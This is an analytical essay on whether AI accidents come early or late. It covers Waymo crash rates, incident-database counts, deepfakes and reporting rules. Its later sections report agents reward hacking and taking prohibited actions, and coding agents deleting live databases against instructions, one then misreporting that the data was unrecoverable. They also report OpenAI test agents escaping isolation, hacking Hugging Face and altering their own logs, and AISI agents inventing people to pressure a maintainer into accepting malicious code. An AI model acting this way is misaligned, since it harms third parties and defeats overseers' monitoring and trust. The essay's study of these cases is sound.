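
| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
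| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The question of timing depends on whether self-driving cars are getting safer, rather than whether they are safer than human drivers. Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes when its fleet had driven 170 million miles, so a further 100 million miles made no visible difference. But each figure is an average over every mile driven so far, which hides recent changes. Figures for Phoenix allow a rough correction. According to Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles there up to December 2025. The average had dropped to 0.56 by June 2026, which implies a rate of about 0.5 in those six months. That would be an improvement, but it rests on about a dozen crashes.

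Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, nearly a fifth of the driverless miles in the company's history. If the number of injury crashes per mile did not change, nearly a fifth of its injury crashes also happened in those three months.

Serious crashes are too rare to show any trend. The rounded rates imply about three of them in 271 million miles. The reported reduction went from 92% at 170 million miles to 95% at 271 million, which is roughly what we would see if all three had happened in the first 170 million miles. Deaths are even harder to judge. At the national average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven, so one death more or less changes the answer. It can also be hard to assign a cause. In one death reported in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into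 the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the cities where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

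People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments.

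An independent study by IIHS, a safety research institute funded by car insurers, reached largely the same conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS researchers read the descriptions in federal crash records one by one to decide which crashes qualified. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, over nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

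The two analyses give different results for individual cities. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco is its best city, with 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage there was only 35%, against 76% in Phoenix. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may also reflect inconsistency over which crashes count as reportable. The overall advantage seems solid to me, but a figure for a single city could easily mislead.

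Critics raise several other objections:

- Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out.
- Robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure.
- The average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.
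- Waymo's cars are new and carry expensive sensors, while many human drivers have old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

The point about empty cars is valid for injuries but weaker for airbag crashes, which depend far less on how many people are on board and are also down by 82%. The objections about old cars and bad drivers concern whether robotaxis are better than the alternative and don't affect the trend in the robotaxis' own accident rate. Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who says that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures.

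Koopman's objection matters most for the timing of accidents, because unusual failures happen when a system meets something its developers did not foresee. In April 2026 a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and others entered closed construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both among recent additions to the AI Incident Database. The fleet had already driven more than 200 million miles. Freeway driving was a fairly new service, however, and experience on city streets had evidently not prepared the software for everything it would meet on freeways.

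In May, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it worked on the problem. According to the Arizona Daily Star, federal records showed no incidents in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so there the company acted before anyone was hurt. Airlines have learned this way since the 1990s, which counts against the premise that safety practice has to come from accidents.

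### Two accidents that changed deployment

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The software detected her several seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. The employee whose job was to take over in an emergency was looking at a phone.

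Uber's cars had driven themselves only a few million miles at that point, whereas Americans drive about 85 million miles for each road death. One death can't establish a rate, but the case fits the early-timing argument well. The person in the car was also not much of a safeguard, which is a problem for the late-timing argument because it relies on human approval.

Uber suspended its tests within nine days, and regulators in several states opened investigations. The company resumed limited testing that December and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora two years later.

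The second case involved Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors that had begun to expand quickly in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with officials about the dragging, and Cruise halted its service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

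Both accidents reduced exposure, as Fukushima did in nuclear power. The test miles that companies reported in California peaked at 1.05 million in August 2023, two months before the Cruise accident. But the industry recovered both times, and Waymo went on to drive hundreds of millions of miles.

The Cruise case also shows how badly news coverage can track risk. Official collision reports for Cruise dropped to almost zero after October 2023 because its cars were off the road, but the AI Incident Database shows an increase in self-driving incidents over the same months. Severity is also hard to judge from the database. It has a field for an incident's overall impact, but Abraham and colleagues found that no self-driving incident had the top rating, not even the Uber death.

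### What a count of incidents mixes together

Most AI has no measure of use equivalent to the miles driven by self-driving cars. The AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a rise of 55%. These totals keep changing because editors continue to add incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

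There is no complete figure for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database numbers its entries in order, so the entry numbers show how fast it is growing. The quarterly figures below come from the entry numbers in successive roundups, starting with Atherton (2025). The last row uses entry 1828, the newest on the database's front page in mid-November 2026.

| Period | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
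| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

Entries are being added to the database nearly twice as fast as a year ago, but many describe older events. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, at least 47 describe events from before 2026. Atherton, who edits the database, explains that one cluster of entries exists because he noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

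Use, harm per use and reporting multiply together in any count of this kind:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harmful events that get recorded

Suppose that use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harm recorded rises by a fifth. The recorded count then rises by 80%. It would rise by the same amount if use and reporting stayed constant and harm per use rose by 80%, so it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether the technology has become safer or more dangerous.

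The share of AI incidents that ends up in a database can change a lot without anyone deciding to report more. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose the record, and then the database must pick up the report and the event must fit its definition. If 70% of the events that reach each filter pass it, about 12% end up in the database. If 80% pass, about 26% do, so the count more than doubles with no change in harm.

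The filters favour some kinds of harm over others. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user is very likely to get through, unlike a credit-scoring model that treats certain neighbourhoods unfairly in a country with few English-language reporters. This bias is likely to make harm seem to come later than it does, because databases are most likely to miss slow harm spread over many people, which is also the kind most likely to be happening already.

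Incident counts also depend on the method used to collect them. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to sort news articles. In mid-November 2026 it listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Some of the excess is double counting. The software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a court case that makes the news for months can be counted as several incidents. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, even though they seem to get more attention. That could mean that AI is causing less harm relative to its use, or only that journalists are writing more about other aspects of AI.

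### How much of the count is deliberate

Much of the record has little to do with accidents. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports an analysis by the news site Cybernews of the 346 incidents then listed for 2025. Of these, 179 involved deepfakes (synthetic voices, images or videos that imitate real people) and 132 were fraud. Since 107 incidents fell into both groups, the two together account for 204 incidents, or 59% of the total.

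Atherton's grouping of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 shows a similar pattern. Scams, influence operations, sexual deepfakes and other misuse of people's identities make up 76 entries, just over half. A few of these are mistakes rather than misuse, such as one in which chatbots misidentified a genuine photograph from the war in Iran. The groups that consist mostly of accidents are smaller, with 18 entries for robots, vehicles and other physical systems, and 19 for errors in formal records, mainly invented citations in court filings. Another 11 entries, on agents and cybersecurity, include both accidents and attacks.

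So the 362 incidents of 2025 probably include no more than about 150 accidents, and few of those were severe. The 55% rise in the total could therefore have happened without any rise in accidents. Deepfake tools became cheaper and better over the same period, which encourages fraud whether or not AI systems are becoming more reliable.

### Deepfakes: a harm that rose and stayed up

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, a case with no official record to check against. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so as a substitute for exposure the researchers used the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave older bookmarks less weight. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for the word "deepfake".

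The adjusted number of incidents was low for five years, jumped in March 2022, and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023. The result held when Abraham and colleagues varied their assumptions, such as how quickly old bookmarks lose weight.

The explanation for the timing is less convincing. Abraham and colleagues link the step to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, more than a year later. The war in Ukraine may have contributed, since a fake video of the Ukrainian president surrendering appeared in March 2022. Their label for the later period, "endemic and unmitigated", is also partly a judgement. Under their own rules, the period would have counted as mitigated, but they overrode the rules because no outside measure had clearly reduced the harm.

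Deepfakes are mostly misuse, so these incidents are not evidence about accident rates, but the contrast with self-driving cars is still relevant. When Uber's car killed someone, officials knew whom to contact, and the company could take all its cars off the road. Nobody can recall a program that thousands of anonymous people have copied. In this analysis, deepfake incidents dropped clearly after the video platform TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after later laws and international declarations.

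Downloaded AI models are equally hard to recall, so a fault in one may keep causing accidents for years after the developer has fixed it.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Abraham's, propose a way to judge trends without complete data. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. If harm grew faster than exposure, each use became more dangerous on average.

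The estimates come from official records where available, otherwise from a combination of partial sources, and failing that from expert judgement. If experts can't narrow the answer to within a factor of 100, the analyst records the question as unclassifiable. A simulation then varies the estimates within their margins of error and counts how often each conclusion results.

For their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated in how many American conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The researchers combined this with user numbers and with OpenAI's test results on how often its models respond badly.

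| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the risk per conversation fell while total harm grew, as with self-driving cars. Incident databases would give a different impression, since matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025.

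The absolute numbers are probably far too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's rates of bad responses from deliberately difficult test conversations and applied them to ordinary conversations and to every other company's chatbots. The whole improvement also depends on OpenAI's own account of its newer models, which cut the assumed rate of bad responses from 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October. Conversations became safer in only 59% of the simulation's runs, compared with 91% for self-driving cars. Nobody knows how often a bad response leads to an injury.

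The method works worst for deliberate harm. Attackers don't announce their attempts, so the failed ones can't be counted, and Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either cyberattacks on banks or deepfake scams. The method is also of limited use for judging whether accidents come early or late. It gives only the direction of change between two periods, so it can't identify a peak and would miss a burst of accidents that began and ended within one period.

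### A projection to 2030

In January 2026 a team from a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict that the number of incidents recorded each year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They expected incidents involving misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety to grow fastest.

Their model multiplies the expected count by a constant factor each year, allows the growth rate to change around 2021, when the count began to rise sharply, and gives more weight to recent years. To test it, the team predicted the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier data alone. The model did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better than the average in 2024, when the count jumped.

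A 6- to 11-fold rise in five years means growth of 43 to 62% a year. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was 55%, so the projection roughly extends the recent trend. The pace of new entries in 2026 is consistent with that so far.

The projection is weak evidence about accidents, though. It predicts the number of entries in a database, most of which record misuse, and changes in reporting affect that number. One person compiled about half of the reports, so the total for 2030 may depend on how much time a few editors have. The model treats incidents as independent, but a single research effort like the one on Kosovo can add many at once. It also assumes that there will be no new policies and that the use of AI won't level off. It counts an embarrassing court filing the same as a death, so it can't help predict when the first severe accident will happen. Forecasts based on asking people about specific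 disasters at least address that question directly.

### What companies would have to publish

California's rules for self-driving cars show that the basic reporting requirement is modest. Companies must report each collision promptly and their total use once a year, or face penalties. For general-purpose AI, the hard part is choosing a unit of use. One run of an AI agent may last ten seconds and another ten hours, and most runs could not hurt anyone. Boeing counts departures instead of miles because much of the danger in flying comes at take-off and landing. The nearest equivalent for agents might be the number of irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and commands to machines. Anthropic's study of tool calls began to count these, but it covered only one sample from one company.

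To settle the dispute over timing, companies would need to publish at least the following, every quarter and on the same definitions:

- the number of agent runs and of irreversible actions, by industry and by model version
- the share of those actions that a person approved beforehand
- the number of accidents and near misses, on a common scale of severity.

The first item would turn accident counts into rates, and the breakdown by model version would show whether new releases push the rate back up. Breaking runs down by industry and recording human approval would show how fast AI is gaining the power to act in dangerous settings. The late-timing argument depends on that speed. A severity scale would show whether the share of accidents that are severe is rising. Abraham and colleagues suggest borrowing the scale that American police use for crash injuries, setting deadlines of 24 hours to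 15 days, and offering legal protection to companies that disclose near misses.

Current laws require much less. In the European Union, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. California's law on the most advanced AI models covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and doesn't require public disclosure either. Even the rules for cars have gaps. IIHS wants a national system that records miles as well as crashes, because reading crash descriptions by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

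A company that considers its usage figures commercially sensitive could publish them as an index, with the first quarter set to 100. Outsiders could still work out whether its accident rate was falling.

If use is the same in two successive years and the accident rate halves, researchers still need about 50 accidents in the first year to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck. There will easily be that many minor accidents. But if severe accidents happened once in 10 million runs, it would take 500 million runs to produce 50 of them. Nobody should wait for 50 severe accidents, so for severe harm, the published record would have to consist mainly of near misses.

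## AI agents in tests and in real incidents

Several of the most serious failures of AI agents so far happened while companies or governments were still testing them. The argument that serious accidents will come late rests mainly on the premise that they can't happen until AI acts on its own in many high-stakes places. That premise needs changing if an agent can do serious damage from inside a laboratory.

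### How often agents cheat

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, and an agent can learn to pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It usually hurts nobody, but it is a common way for agents to do things their users would forbid, and it happens often enough to measure.

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published the cheating rates of leading models across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

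The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the average depends heavily on which models people use. If a company gives 99% of such tasks to the model that cheats least and 1% to the one that cheats most, that 1% accounts for 44% of the cheating. Models also rank differently on other tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attacks hiding malicious instructions in the input succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

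TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* presents the cheating results as progress by OpenAI and Anthropic, but one round of tests can't show a trend. That would require testing successive models from the same developer on the same scenarios. TechRadar also quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day, so even a rate that looks small adds up. Over 100 such chances, the probability that an agent cheats at least once is 55% at Astra's rate and 98% at Fable's. Real tasks probably present these chances less often than the test scenarios, which testers wrote to include one.

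The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied cheating on its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or took an explicitly prohibited action. According to The Decoder, every leading model in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that checked the runs may have missed some cases. It also warns that harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

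*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks closer to ordinary office work, with naturally arising shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. It also chains tasks together to imitate longer jobs, since an agent that behaves well for ten steps may not do so for a thousand.

### Longer tasks leave more room for error

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the agent completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year.

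Longer tasks can cancel out better reliability. Suppose an agent has the same small chance p of making a serious mistake at every step. A task of n steps then contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| | Chance of a mistake per step | Steps per task | Tasks with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9.5% |
| Newer agent, same tasks | 1 in 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% |
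| Newer agent, longer tasks | 1 in 4,000 | 1,000 | 22% |

The newer agent makes a quarter as many errors per step, but when its tasks are ten times as long, more than twice as many of them go wrong.

Whether this means more accidents depends on how much work people give the agents. The older agent averages one mistake per 1,000 steps and the newer one averages one per 4,000, so the newer agent is safer for the same amount of work. Accidents increase only if people respond by giving it more than four times as much work, which is plausible given how fast use is growing.

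Longer tasks also delay the discovery of mistakes. If a person checks only the final result, a mistake made at a random point goes unnoticed, on average, for about 50 steps in a 100-step task and 500 steps in a 1,000-step task, while the agent continues to build on it.

A longer time horizon doesn't show that failures are becoming rarer in practice. By definition, an agent fails half of the tasks that are as long as its horizon, whether that is one hour or 27, though most of these failures only waste time.

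The formula is also too simple. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, an agent would complete 80% of tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Agents evidently can't do some short tasks at all, so keeping tasks short protects users less than you would expect from the table.

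Figures from real work show slower progress than METR's tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By the formula, the rate of mistakes per hour of work nearly halved in seven months. At METR's pace, it would have fallen to about a quarter of its starting level. Still, a researcher who moved from the shorter tasks in March to the longer ones in October would have seen the failure rate fall from 77% to 65%, even though the tasks were twice as long. No company has published how fast the tasks people give AI agents are getting longer.

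Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. If so, companies will have good reason to wait longer before they leave agents alone with long jobs. That would delay accidents, though some companies may not wait.

METR's estimate of the growth rate looks more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

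METR's results also depend on the kind of task. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Deciding whether to stop and ask a person also takes judgement, so a long time horizon on coding tasks is weak evidence that an agent will decide correctly.

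### Coding agents that destroyed data

The simplest accidents with agents have happened to people using ordinary products. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding company. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

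In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files after being asked to move them to a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

In all three cases the agent had the authority to delete things, and nobody approved the deletion. That fits the premise about the power to act in the argument for late accidents, though the harm was small and affected only one user or company at a time. The remedies, such as separate backups and limits on who can delete what, are also old.

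### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the largest collection of its kind, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. METR gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which studied agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

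Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Two companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's reports on new models account for 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly its models behave. METR chose its own 18 from a much larger number because they were the most interesting, and it acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld far worse incidents. The collection therefore shows what agents can do but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

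Agents combined overreach with deception in 25 cases, and in five of these they took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But none of them effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The study's main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR thought the agents were far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

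### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to measure what it could do.

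The test consisted of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Agents that got stuck on these rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. The agents were supposed to work separately but began exchanging messages. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reviewed the events at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two groups identified 1,200 agents that had communicated and 700 that joined the attack.

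By then the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate, and they also began altering the records of their own actions. None of the incidents in METR's collection from the spring had gone that far. Making the answers look legitimate was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

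According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

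The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data were affected. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what it meant. They closed the security holes they knew about and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ones. BOAC had made a similar mistake when it put the Comet back into service after fixes based on guesswork.

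Communication between agents also makes rare failures matter more. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to do something forbidden. There is a 70% chance that at least one finds it. If the agents share what they learn, all 1,200 can then use it, whereas if they work separately, only about one can on average. In Perrow's terms, the agents became tightly coupled, although OpenAI had designed the test to keep them apart.

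OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model. It delayed its most advanced training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. The time OpenAI staff recorded on safety and alignment research rose 77% between January and September, and the company reports that growth picked up after the incident. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it fits the definition because it alarmed people and the damage was recoverable.

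### The AI Security Institute's test runs

A similar case followed within days, when agents under test at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, so this was an incident but not an accident.

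AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out the most the models could do. The agents had therefore not escaped from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This looks like a mild case of the normalization of deviance.

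The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in a combined 44 runs. Even these rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left behind.

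### Early in time, but only with autonomy

These events came early in calendar time, when the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no public users. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release.

But every one of these agents could take many actions in a row without a person approving them. The late-timing argument therefore seems right that serious harm requires the power to act. That power does not seem to need to spread widely first, though, because one company can run a thousand agents in a single test, using its newest model with reduced safeguards.

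The tests were unusual, as defenders of the late-timing argument can point out. OpenAI and AISI both asked agents to hack, gave them very hard problems and removed protections that public products have. AISI has also seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. These are good reasons not to apply its 8% to ordinary use. However, METR's collection and the deleted databases include milder examples of the same behaviour in ordinary work, and AISI's staff were watching for security problems more closely than most companies do. Even OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing.

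AI companies' own use of AI is becoming a large source of exposure to accidents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. Some of this use involves unreleased models.

The incidents also weaken the premise about slow adoption. A hospital can avoid mistakes by its own AI agents by not using any, but another organisation's agent could still break into its computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The harm an escaped agent does therefore depends less on who has adopted AI than on which systems it can reach over the internet and how well those systems are defended.

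So far, though, the harm has been modest. Nobody has reported a death from any of these cases, and people caught the worst attempts at AISI in time. If the late-timing argument is only about accidents that kill many people, these events don't refute it. For accidents on that scale, the most important case is a missile strike.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Estimates of the total death toll range from at least 150 to more than 170. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the higher figure.

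A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. According to The New York Times (2026), officers had drawn up the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, which American forces were attacking. The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The school had been there for several years and had a website, according to Air Force Times.

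The military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that included Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, investigators found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the military missed the analyst's note and its systems didn't share information with each other.

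Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on over-reliance on AI, as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Maven drew criticism after the strike, but that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing the target. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

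Whether Minab was an AI accident depends on how close the connection has to be.

| What has to be true | Is it true of Minab? |
|---|---|
| The military used AI to choose targets in the campaign | Yes |
| AI selected or processed this target | Not publicly established |
| Without AI, the strike would not have happened | Unknown |
| The AI system made an error of its own, beyond using bad data | No public evidence |
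| AI acted without human approval | No, as far as anyone has reported |

Some records require only the first condition. The AI Incident Database lists the strike as *Incident 1492*, with "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title. The strike counts as an accident caused by AI only if the third condition is met. The last condition matters to anyone who expects the first disaster to come from an autonomous agent.

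Bad data can cause such a strike without any AI. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the American government blamed outdated maps. To show that AI made the Minab strike more likely, investigators would need to compare the share of wrongly chosen targets with and without AI.

AI could still have contributed without making any error. With a thousand targets in a day, even 20 teams working around the clock would have had less than half an hour for each, which leaves little time to notice that a building has become a school. And if AI lets a military strike many more targets at the same error rate, more strikes will hit the wrong building, which is the growth effect in the model of accident counts.

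Minab is a problem for the late-timing argument even if the software worked as designed. Armed forces face some of the highest stakes of any user, yet they did not adopt AI slowly. As far as is known, people also approved the strikes, but this did not protect the school.

Older cases raise the same problem of definition. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a sensor. The AI Incident Database includes the crashes, though the software followed fixed rules and most engineers would not call it AI. If every automated system counts, the first mass-casualty AI accident can be dated to the first crash, in October 2018. If any use of AI in the chain of decisions counts, it can be dated to Minab. If an autonomous system has to make the fatal error, it arguably hasn't happened yet. Forecasters who set a threshold in deaths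 also have to choose among these definitions.

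## Forecasts of the first major AI accident

Researchers have also asked forecasters directly when the first major AI accident will come. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and members of the public several times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that the wording of a question and the choice of respondents can distort any survey, but returning to the same panel at least lets researchers see individuals change their minds.

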